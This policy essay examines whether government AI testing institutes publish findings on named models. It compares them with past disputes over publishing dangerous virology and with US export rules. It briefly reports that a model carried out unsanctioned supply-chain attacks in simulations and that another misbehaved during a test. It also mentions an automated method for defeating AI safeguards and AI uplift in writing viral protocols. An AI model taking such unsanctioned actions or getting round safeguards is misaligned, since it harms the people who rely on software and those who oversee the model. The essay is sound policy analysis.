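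Even so, the report contains findings on a very sensitive subject. People without a scientific background tried to write a protocol for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for producing live virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used advanced AI models as for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI. The result concerns written plans, and following one in a laboratory is much harder. UK AISI published the size of the effect without the protocols, much as supporters of separate open and classified tracks recommend.

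However, leaving out the models' names makes the findings less useful to customers. UK AISI reported that its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat the biological safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier, but it called the better-protected model only "Model B". A hospital or university choosing between the two companies' products couldn't use this finding.

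The institute has named models far more often since then. Before the change of name its blog had two posts on tests of named models, both written with its American counterpart. It had none in the seven months between the change of name and Beaumont's arrival, five during his time as director, and three since he left:

- **Under Beaumont:** alignment tests of three Claude models, hacking tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, a comparison of open-weight models, and the joint report with CAISI on Kimi K3.
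- **Since August 2026:** a study of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, an analysis of why Mythos 5 misbehaved during one of the institute's own tests, and hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The critics of February 2025 might have predicted the seven-month gap, but not the later increase. GCHQ probably didn't cause that increase. Models became much better at hacking in 2026, which gave the institute more to report and the government more reason to warn people. The counts are also small, cover only one blog, and don't measure how much each post discloses. Still, they show that a testing body run by an intelligence official can publish more about named models than it did before.

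The institute also published findings that companies would not like to read. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In February it described an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems. Such a description is closer to a method of attack than a test score is, and many supporters of secrecy would want to keep it private.

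UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the network used for the Kimi K3 test, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and security specialists had reviewed its design, so a model has to find a weakness that the designers missed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). A standard calculation puts its true success rate between about 76% and 100%. As in earlier tests, the testers had switched off the developer's safeguards.

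The NCSC, which is part of an intelligence agency, responded by publicly telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, and it used a civilian body's published finding to support this warning. It has also worked with UK AISI on public advice about using AI for cyber defence and on how to disclose flaws in AI safeguards. Unlike a purely secret agency, the NCSC has to persuade companies to improve their security, so it has a reason to want evidence made public.

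UK AISI also gives away much of its testing software. It released Inspect, its main toolkit, in April 2024, and has since added tools for isolating AI agents during tests and for reading their transcripts. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute's tools have spread to safety nonprofits around the world.

Much of UK AISI's work with defence agencies may never appear in its public output. Dstl and GCHQ could, for example, run classified tests with its help. The British record therefore shows only that such work can coexist with a large open programme.

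### France's defence-led institute

France gave a defence and security body a formal part in running its institute, INESIA. InDiplomacy reported that the government announced the institute on 31 January 2025 and put two organisations in charge: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works under the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise, a civilian economic body.

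Four existing organisations do the technical work (LNE, 2025). LNE is a measurement laboratory that has carried out more than 1,500 AI evaluations, Inria is the national institute for computer science research, PEReN gives technical help to regulators, and ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency. Their shared tasks are to evaluate AI models, make advanced ones secure and support regulation.

Whether the SGDSN counts as a defence body depends on the definition. It coordinates security policy across ministries and has no troops, so in some ways it is more like a national security staff than the Pentagon. But Clara Chappaz, the minister who launched INESIA, told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the SGDSN and ANSSI were among the bodies contributing to a defence strategy review under the armed forces minister. On paper, then, defence officials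 have more say over INESIA than Dstl or GCHQ has over UK AISI.

INESIA would be the best test of whether defence control leads to secrecy if it had a longer record. France took part in joint tests with other countries in 2025, one of which included hacking, and the participants published the results. The SGDSN's role therefore didn't stop France from doing open work on a sensitive subject. But those tests were meant for publication from the start, so they are weak evidence of what the SGDSN would allow if INESIA found something alarming on its own. INESIA is also still young, and won't reach the age at which UK AISI published its first trends report, about 25 months, until the end of February 2027.

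### Japan and the European Union

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has no armed forces or signals intelligence agency, and national security remains the responsibility of the member states. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, a power that UK AISI and CAISI lack. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain, so they can't publish everything they learn from inspecting a model.

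Japan's AI Safety Institute works within a civilian agency for information technology. Its *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* announces two public reports on tests with other countries and mentions no defence agency. Japanese defence officials have no visible part in this work, though they may still have contact with the institute.

Neither body appears to have published as much about individual models as UK AISI has. If so, the absence of a strong defence role isn't enough to produce a large public record. A testing body also needs staff, access to models and a government that wants the results known.

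### Comparing the five bodies

| Body | Parent body | Defence role | Power to publish | Public findings on named models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | NSA and others on taskforce; NSA authority over separate hacking tests | Limited by agreements; reports reportedly paused in June 2026 | Chinese models; no report devoted to an American one since 2024 |
| UK AISI | Civilian science ministry, then Cabinet Office | Dstl and GCHQ expertise; director from GCHQ in 2025–26 | Publishes in its own name, under ministers | American and Chinese models |
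| INESIA | Prime minister's defence secretariat and an economic directorate | Joint leadership | Unclear | Joint tests |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | None evident | Limited by confidentiality duties | Joint tests |
| Japan AISI | Civilian technology agency | None evident | Unclear | Joint tests |

The last column gives a minimum for INESIA, the EU AI Office and Japan's institute, whose partner organisations also publish research of their own.

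UK AISI has close defence links and the fullest public record, which refutes the claim that a civilian body must stop publishing once defence agencies join its work. But five bodies are too few to show whether defence participation makes secrecy more likely on average. Among the three with the clearest defence roles, a larger role doesn't consistently go with less publication, and even if it did, chance alone would produce that order one time in six.

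The British case also covers only some kinds of participation. GCHQ lent UK AISI a director and Dstl lends it expertise, but neither agency is known to have formal authority over its findings. In the United States, the NSA does have such authority over the classified hacking tests. Britain is therefore good evidence that a safety body can use defence advice and staff and still publish, but it provides almost no evidence about what would happen if GCHQ decided which results counted.

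Funding could easily explain why UK AISI publishes more than CAISI, but it doesn't explain why they report on different countries' models. The budget ratios given by ABC News and Transformer imply that UK AISI has roughly $80–90 million a year, several times CAISI's budget, and Transformer credits it with more than three times the staff. Since September 2025, CAISI has issued five reports on named models, all of them Chinese, while six of UK AISI's eight posts concern American ones.

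Access to models doesn't explain it well either. UK AISI can't compel companies to share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so, like CAISI, it depends on the goodwill of largely the same companies. UK AISI needed OpenAI's help to test GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, so at least one American developer has cooperated with a government test whose results became public.

Developers may have more to fear from a public report by their own government than by a foreign one. In June 2026, CAISI's parent department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier. An alarming report from CAISI could help justify taking a company's product off the market, while a British one may embarrass the company. Companies could therefore reasonably accept publication by the British institute and resist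 it by CAISI, even if no defence agency asked them to. The confidentiality terms each institute has signed would show whether companies treat the two differently.

The two governments' politics also differ. According to Transformer, CAISI's director, a former Anthropic researcher, was dismissed in April partly because of the White House's hostility to Anthropic. UK AISI has also moved closer to its head of government, and it went on to publish the GPT-6 Astra and Zero Energy results. On 30 November the prime minister's office published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated the day before. A testing body that is close to a leader can still publish its findings, but its openness then depends on what that leader wants.

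### Joint tests and shared secrets

National institutes also test models together through NAAIMES, the international network whose members include all five bodies or their governments. Its second joint exercise, published in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea contributed, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The EU AI Office helped run the hacking part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

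The published lists of participants for these two exercises don't include the United States. The participants could evidently test agents' hacking skills and publish their methods without US involvement. But the exercises aimed mainly to improve testing methods, so they didn't require anyone to disclose a new danger in an unreleased model.

The United States has remained a member of the network. CAISI hosted the network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego and said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in later discussions (CAISI, 2026). Britain became the network's coordinator at about the same time (Digital Watch, *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*). In July 2026, weeks after the reported halt to CAISI's reports, members met in Seoul and issued a public document on good testing practice.

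Secrecy in one country can still restrict the others when they share materials. Suppose Britain, Japan and the United States each contribute 20 hacking tasks to a joint test, and the American tasks come from a classified military exercise. Japanese testers might not be allowed to see those tasks, and British testers might see them only if they agreed not to publish. All three countries could publish results for the 40 open tasks. They couldn't safely publish a single score for all 60, because readers could subtract the open results to work out the score on the classified tasks. American export law might also stop CAISI from sending some of its tasks abroad.

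The three members could avoid the problem by using only open tasks, but the test would be less realistic. They could also run the classified tasks separately and leave them out of the joint report. Either way, one member's secrecy would determine what the group tests together, but each member could still publish what it found with its own materials.

That is roughly what has happened between Britain and the United States. UK AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra while CAISI was releasing no reports on American models. The joint Kimi K3 report left the leading American models anonymous, possibly because the United States preferred it, but UK AISI had already named Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in its own reports. American secrecy therefore hasn't prevented Britain from publishing about American models, though nobody outside the two governments knows whether it has kept particular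 findings out of British reports.

Private sharing could also keep an institute from publishing findings it reached independently. If CAISI told UK AISI in confidence that a model could break into a certain kind of router, and British testers discovered the same thing a month later, CAISI might suspect that a British report had used its secret, so UK AISI might delay or drop the finding. UK AISI could reduce this risk by recording its own tests and results before opening a partner's confidential ones, so that it could later prove which findings were its own.

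## Did publishing dangerous biology help attackers?

Supporters of secrecy assume that publishing a dangerous finding helps attackers. The American and British records on AI testing can't confirm this, because detailed reports on dangerous models are too new. Biologists have argued about the same assumption since at least 2001. They have had five well-documented disputes over work that critics thought might help terrorists, and nobody has publicly linked an attack to that work. This offers only limited reassurance, because biological attacks are rare and a government that used the research in a secret weapons programme would try to hide it.

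### Who gains from a published result

A useful framework for comparing these disputes comes from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders, and their answer depends mainly on three things:

- what attackers would have known anyway, because they could discover it themselves or learn it from each other;
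- whether attackers can use the result, which may take rare skills and equipment;
- whether defenders can turn it into a remedy that reaches the people at risk at a bearable cost.

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 100 groups want a biological weapon. Three could discover the result themselves, and 90 couldn't use it even if they knew it, so publishing it helps the other seven. If the paper also contains instructions that 20 of the 90 could follow, it helps 27. Redaction is meant to stop those 20 by removing the instructions while keeping the main result public.

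Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defence of publication that a rival will soon publish the same thing, because every laboratory could reason that way and all of them would publish. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That rule is good for a field that can coordinate, but less useful to a single government, which can't stop foreign laboratories from publishing.

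Remedies differ greatly between fields. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users online. When a researcher revealed a weakness in master-key locks in 2003, building owners could fully fix it only by replacing their lock systems. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. The framework deliberately leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so a paper could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

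### Mousepox, 1918 influenza, poisoned milk and horsepox

In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus much more lethal. The altered virus killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some vaccinated ones. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone could use the same idea to defeat the smallpox vaccine.

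Earlier papers on a related virus had suggested the same result, so a specialist might have guessed it. An attacker would also have needed smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories, one American and one Russian. Few attackers could have used the paper in 2001. It gave defenders a warning that vaccination alone might not be enough, but it didn't offer a remedy.

The 1918 influenza papers gave attackers something they were much less likely to have. In 2005 American scientists published the full genetic sequence of the virus, which had killed at least 50 million people, and reported that they had rebuilt it. An attacker couldn't have found the virus in nature, because it no longer circulated. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a new panel that advised the US government, recommended full publication. Paul Keim, who later became its acting chair, wished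 the board had taken more time, according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* in Scientific American, first published in *Nature*.

Very few people could have rebuilt the 1918 flu virus in 2005, but more can as laboratory techniques improve, and nobody can withdraw the published sequence. However, defenders have good remedies. In 2010 researchers reported that the vaccine against the 2009 pandemic flu protected mice from the 1918 virus.

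Also in 2005, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled how botulinum toxin would spread if someone poisoned part of the US milk supply. A Health Department official called the paper a road map for terrorists and asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish it. The journal delayed the paper for about a month, then published it. Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, argued that terrorists could already find the critical information online.

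Of the four, the milk paper has the strongest defence on remedies because, as with a software flaw, a limited number of companies could fix the weakness once they knew about it. Dairies could improve their security, test more milk and change its heat treatment. A private warning might have achieved much of this, but publication also let outsiders press the companies to act.

The horsepox paper is harder to defend. In 2018 a Canadian team described how it had built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox isn't a serious threat to people, but critics said the work showed that someone could recreate smallpox without access to the two official stocks. The idea was already public, because a World Health Organization committee had described the work before the paper came out. The paper added laboratory details, which mostly help people who couldn't have worked them out for themselves. The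 team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, but health authorities already had vaccines that worked. The most useful response was for DNA suppliers to check their customers' orders, which they could do without those details.

The horsepox work also made the mousepox paper more worrying. In 2001 a reviewer could reasonably have said that the mousepox result was useless to anyone without smallpox, but seventeen years later that was less reassuring. No reviewer could reasonably have foreseen this, which supports the argument that harmless pieces can form a harmful whole. The argument doesn't give review boards a workable rule, though, because they would have to withhold a great deal of biology to cover everything a later discovery might make dangerous.

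### The bird flu papers

The longest dispute concerned H5N1 bird flu. Anthony Fauci, who directed the federal institute that funded much of the country's infectious disease research, testified that the virus had killed nearly 60% of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it since 2003 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). H5N1 rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them, but scientists didn't know whether it could evolve to do so.

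In 2011 two teams found that altered forms of H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in humans. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects after an expert panel asked for research on how bird flu might start to spread between people. Robert Webster, a virologist on that panel, told *Nature* that it had looked closely at laboratory safety, but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

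Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In his memoir *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the NSABB, writes that White House national security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Health Department, which asked the board for advice. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* instead says the journals' editors asked for the review. In both accounts, the board gave its advice after scientists had written the papers and spent the federal money.

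The board's members spent more than five weeks on the papers, exchanged hundreds of emails and held over 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November 2011 they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never before recommended a restriction. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

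NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the reasoning. The board thought the world needed to know that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, so that health officials could prepare for a pandemic. But publishing the details would let others make such a virus. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction at first but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the experiments. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, he had concluded that the Goldilocks zone was large. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher, stressed that publication could not be undone.

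### Why restricted access failed

The board proposed publishing only the conclusions and giving the full papers to approved scientists and health officials. People tracking bird flu in Asia could then look for the dangerous mutations.

In December 2011 the Health Department accepted the plan, but nobody could make it work. Someone had to decide which people in which countries deserved access, check their identities and make sure they kept the data secure. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for this and "no agency was willing to take it on". Francis Collins, the NIH director, told the board that export-control rules and other countries' freedom of information laws ruled out a quick solution.

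The plan also threatened a 2011 WHO agreement between countries to share flu viruses and information. Countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, would probably have seen redaction as a refusal to share findings they needed. The board's members worried that foreign governments would then cooperate less, which could leave the United States with worse information about new outbreaks. Secrecy can therefore weaken a country's defences if they depend on information from abroad.

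In February 2012 the WHO held a closed meeting whose participants, mostly flu researchers, called for full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka explained there that their viruses didn't necessarily kill the ferrets, which many people hadn't understood. Secrecy contributed to this misunderstanding. Ehrlich recalls that outsiders who hadn't read the papers spread false accounts of them, and board members couldn't correct those accounts without breaking their promise of confidentiality.

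### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It read revised manuscripts, questioned both scientists, and had access to a classified security briefing and unpublished data on the spread of H5N1. It voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper, which described a less dangerous hybrid virus. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

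The majority concluded that Fouchier's revised paper didn't give anyone an immediate way to cause harm, because the altered viruses no longer seemed to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the results to help officials monitor outbreaks and choose vaccine strains. The minority thought the viruses might be as lethal as natural H5N1 and that the paper would help someone misuse them soon. They doubted that health officials could use the mutations to stop a pandemic, since existing monitoring couldn't detect a dangerous strain in time. The natural virus might also evolve differently, and the papers could then direct attention to the wrong mutations.

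When the members voted 12 to 6 for publication, restricted access was effectively off the table, and they could recommend only full publication or none. Keim said that even the 12 who voted for publication were uneasy about how dangerous the virus might be, and that he and several others still preferred controlled access. A member who thought publication somewhat risky but total secrecy worse would have voted with the majority, so the vote does not show that two-thirds of the members thought the details were harmless.

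Osterholm complained afterwards that the organisers had stacked the meeting with flu researchers who had an interest in the outcome, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Amy Patterson, the NIH official who ran the board, disagreed. Both sides on the board still agreed that governments urgently needed a way to share sensitive results with people who legitimately needed them.

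### The Dutch export licence

The American board could only give advice, but the Dutch government could enforce export rules, and it held that Fouchier needed a licence to send his revised paper to *Science* in the United States. The European rules covered technical information about dangerous viruses as well as the viruses themselves, but exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain.

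Fouchier objected that his work was basic research, but he applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether he had needed one. In September 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government and rejected both exemptions. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish such work.

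The licence barely delayed the paper, but the case showed that a government could treat submission to a foreign journal as an export. It could do this without classifying the research or involving a defence agency in it. US export law has its own rules and exemptions for research.

Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work that might make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They extended the pause to about a year, according to Epstein (2025), *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The pause didn't apply to publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the methods became public while the scientists who knew them best had paused their own work.

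### Security expertise on the board

The NSABB had 25 voting seats for experts in fields including biology, public health, national security, biodefence and law enforcement. Fifteen federal departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, could also send non-voting members. If security experts tended to favour secrecy, this should have been visible in the board's votes.

The first vote can't show such a tendency, because it was unanimous. Microbiologists supported redaction along with everyone else. The second vote did divide the board, but only a few members' positions are public:

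| Member | Field | Position on Fouchier's paper in March 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| David Relman | Microbiology | Voted against publication |
| Michael Osterholm | Public health | Still had concerns about the revised paper |
| Michael Imperiale | Virology | Favoured publication |
| Paul Keim | Microbiology | Declined to reveal his vote |

None of the four was mainly a security specialist, and two members with similar training in biology disagreed. These names show no pattern, though a full list of votes might. The majority moved towards publication at a meeting that included a classified security briefing, but the board never said what the briefing contained or whether it changed anyone's mind.

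Professional interest is another possible explanation. The NIH had paid for the bird flu research, ran the board and funded some of its members. Imperiale admitted that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Flu researchers at the WHO meeting also favoured publication, but this doesn't prove bias, because they knew more than most people about the research's benefits and how hard it was to repeat.

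### Evidence of misuse and benefit

Terrorists have wanted biological weapons but have usually lacked the skill to make them. Senator Joseph Lieberman told the 2012 hearing that al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula had appealed for "brothers with degrees in microbiology or chemistry". A group still looking for biologists probably can't use an advanced virology paper. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and plenty of money, but its attempted attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax caused no known deaths.

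The 2001 anthrax letters, which led to the creation of the NSABB, suggest that inside access can matter more than published papers. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent them, although a National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had expertise and materials that terrorists without inside access would struggle to acquire.

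But the lack of a known attack based on the five disputes is weak evidence that publication was safe. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack with an engineered virus would have been 1% without the bird flu papers, and that publication doubled it to 2%. The chances of seeing no attack in 14 years would be

0.99¹⁴ ≈ 87% without the papers, and 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 75% with them.

Someone who initially thought publication was equally likely to have doubled the risk of a biological attack or left it unchanged should now put the chance that it was harmless at only about 54%. But if such an attack would kill ten million people on average, an additional 1% chance each year would mean 100,000 expected deaths a year.

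States could also have used the research without anyone finding out. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for nearly two decades after it signed the treaty banning such weapons, and Western governments learned how large it was mainly from defectors. A modern programme could draw on published papers without releasing a virus. But a state with that much expertise might well make the same discoveries itself, so publication probably helps it less than it would help a moderately skilled group.

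The benefits are hard to measure for similar reasons. Public health laboratories now consult lists that include mutations from the bird flu papers, which the board had first wanted to cut, when assessing new strains. But scientists already watched for other signs that bird flu was adapting to mammals, and nobody can say how much earlier the new mutations would let them detect a pandemic strain. Approved laboratories could also have used the mutations under the restricted-access plan if governments had managed to run it.

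As far as the evidence shows, publication hasn't caused a disaster, but its effect on the risk of one remains unknown. The case for withholding was strongest for laboratory details that did little to help defenders, as with horsepox, and weakest for the milk paper, which identified a weakness that companies could fix.

### American policy since the bird flu papers

After 2012 the US government focused on deciding which experiments to fund, so that fewer disputes would start after a manuscript was finished. In 2007 the board had proposed a framework for reviewing such research, but it was still waiting for an official response in late 2011, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The government released its first policy on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting to reconsider the papers. It required agencies to look for risky projects that involved at least one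 of 15 pathogens and toxins and at least one of seven kinds of result.

In 2013 the Health Department added stricter rules for some bird flu research. In October 2014 the government halted funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. It was responding to accidents unrelated to publication, in which federal laboratories had mishandled live anthrax and discovered old vials of smallpox.

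The Health Department lifted its halt in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals that might create pandemic pathogens. Epstein reports that it reviewed only four in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded the less risky parts of another and rejected one. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the policy missed most of the work. The 2017 guidance also left more room for withholding details, because it asked scientists to communicate results "responsibly", where the 2013 rules had expected them to share results "broadly".

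A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for some of the research. The replacement policy, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), was issued in July 2026 and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as work that could make a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. One of the seven is recreating an extinct agent, so the ban would probably cover a new project like the 1918 influenza work. It would probably not have stopped the horsepox project, which a company paid for and a Canadian university carried out.

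A single review body will examine projects that might cross the line, normally within 90 days. Defence and intelligence agencies will be able to give it information, but it only makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. This is a modest form of defence participation. The body must publish an annual report that omits anything that might compromise national security.

Much less of the policy deals with publication. It suggests that journals "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts but doesn't require it. Research institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but the policy doesn't define what that includes. The policy also counts information hazards as a possible harm to society, so an agency could refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what the resulting paper would reveal.

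The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some supporters of tighter rules feared that vague wording would confuse researchers. The policy generally doesn't prohibit purely computational research, such as designing a biological agent with software. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a White House group would instead monitor how AI and biology develop together.

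### Where AI findings differ

Refusing to fund an experiment, the policy American officials now prefer in biology, can prevent a dangerous virus from existing. This policy has no close equivalent in AI testing, because an AI model keeps the abilities it already has even if no one tests it. A government could, however, apply the policy to the training of new models.

AI tests are also much easier to repeat than Fouchier's experiment, which another laboratory could check only by making a dangerous virus under strict containment. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark without creating a new model. Withholding details may work better for an unreleased model, but perhaps not for long. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 language model over fears about fake text, and two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version.

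An AI test finding that developers can fix resembles the milk paper more than the bird flu papers. But Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that fixes would be as easy as in computer security, because AI can exploit human habits. They cited a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, exploiting a trust in familiar voices that a company can't patch.

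Their warning mainly concerned research that helps people build AI systems, and a test score helps an attacker much less than such research does. A tested method for getting a model to design a pathogen would be more like the horsepox paper, whose details were more useful to attackers than to defenders.

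## Export rules and foreign researchers

American export law can restrict access to unclassified AI findings by nationality, much as Dutch export rules held up Fouchier's bird flu paper until he had a licence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this law to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own researchers, from two of Anthropic's models.

### When a conversation is an export

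The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and information that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. Before showing a result to a foreign colleague, an evaluation team has to check four things:

1. **Whether the result is "technology".** The term means information necessary to develop, produce or use some product. Instructions for building an attack tool could qualify. A benchmark score usually wouldn't, because nobody can build anything with it.
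2. **Whether an exemption applies.** The regulations leave out published information and the results of fundamental research.
3. **Whether showing it would "release" it to a foreign person.** CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, a copy of the rule, covers inspection that reveals the technology, as well as spoken and written exchanges.
4. **Whether that person's country requires a licence for this technology.** Much of what the regulations cover can go to most countries without one.

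Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not cover object code, the form that computers run. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", a group that includes many refugees. An Indian engineer on a work visa is therefore a foreign person until they get a green card.

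The exemption for published information, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers anything available to the public without limits on sharing it further. It also covers a manuscript sent to a foreign editor or co-author if the writer intends it to be made public. An American scientist can therefore usually submit a paper abroad without the kind of licence Fouchier needed.

Fundamental research is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. Section 734.8, as BIS publishes it, exempts the results if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. Federal scientists can put their work through their agency's normal review without losing the exemption. But technical results become subject to the regulations once someone decides to keep them restricted.

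The reported order to pause CAISI's reports may therefore have brought technical details under export rules. Staff could share those details with foreign researchers while they intended to publish them, but perhaps not once officials held them back. It is unclear whether a temporary pause is enough to trigger the rules, and the exemption returns once the restrictions end. Still, an instruction not to publish can restrict access to a finding by nationality, even if nobody intended that.

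### Why the rules exempt fundamental research

The exemption comes from a Cold War dispute. In the early 1980s, Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities. In August 1982, scientists withdrew about 100 unclassified papers from an engineering conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected.

A National Academy of Sciences panel was already studying the problem under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The Corson report, published that September as *Scientific Communication and National Security*, found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology but that very little of it came through open science. The panel wanted the government to leave most university research alone and classify the small part that needed secrecy. It also accepted a narrow grey area,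 in which the government might keep some foreigners out of unclassified work. Research belonged there only if it met four conditions:

- the field was moving quickly from basic science to application;
- the work had direct military uses;
- it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally strict controls.

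Research on AI hacking would often meet the first three conditions today, with China in place of the Soviet Union, but would often fail the fourth because Chinese companies release capable models of their own.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, made classification the proper way to control federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories. It ruled out other restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". President George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory still cites it in its export control guidance. The laboratory warns staff that a project loses its exemption from export controls if they agree to limits on publication or on the citizenship of team members.

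NSDD-189 protects AI testers less than it seems to. It doesn't apply to a company's privately funded tests, and it makes an exception for statutes, so export law can still apply. A later president can also change it, because it is a presidential policy.

The most thorough official criticism of the deemed export rule came from a committee that the Commerce Department appointed. The department's inspector general had suggested judging people by their country of birth, and universities and companies objected. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, led by the former Lockheed Martin chief executive Norman Augustine, reported in December 2007 that the rule no longer served its purpose. It thought the government was trying to restrict far too much knowledge while other countries were producing more and more of it. It wanted a shorter list of technologies, reviewed every year by outside scientists,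 and simpler rules for organisations that had earned the government's trust.

The committee also thought that citizenship was a poor guide to loyalty. Under the rule, a researcher who spent 20 years in Chinese military laboratories and then became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, while one who left Iran as a baby and has only an Iranian passport counts as Iranian. The committee wanted officials to consider a person's whole history, but BIS still uses the most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

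### A tester on a work visa

Suppose an American nonprofit tests an unreleased AI model for hacking ability, and one of its testers is an Indian citizen on a work visa. The team writes up its method for publication. It also keeps a private transcript in which the model turns a browser flaw into a working attack, and the developer gives the team a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

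| Material | Do the regulations cover it? | Does the team need a licence to share it with the tester? |
|---|---|---|
| Public method | No | No |
| Exploit transcript | Probably | Possibly, depending on its content and on exceptions |
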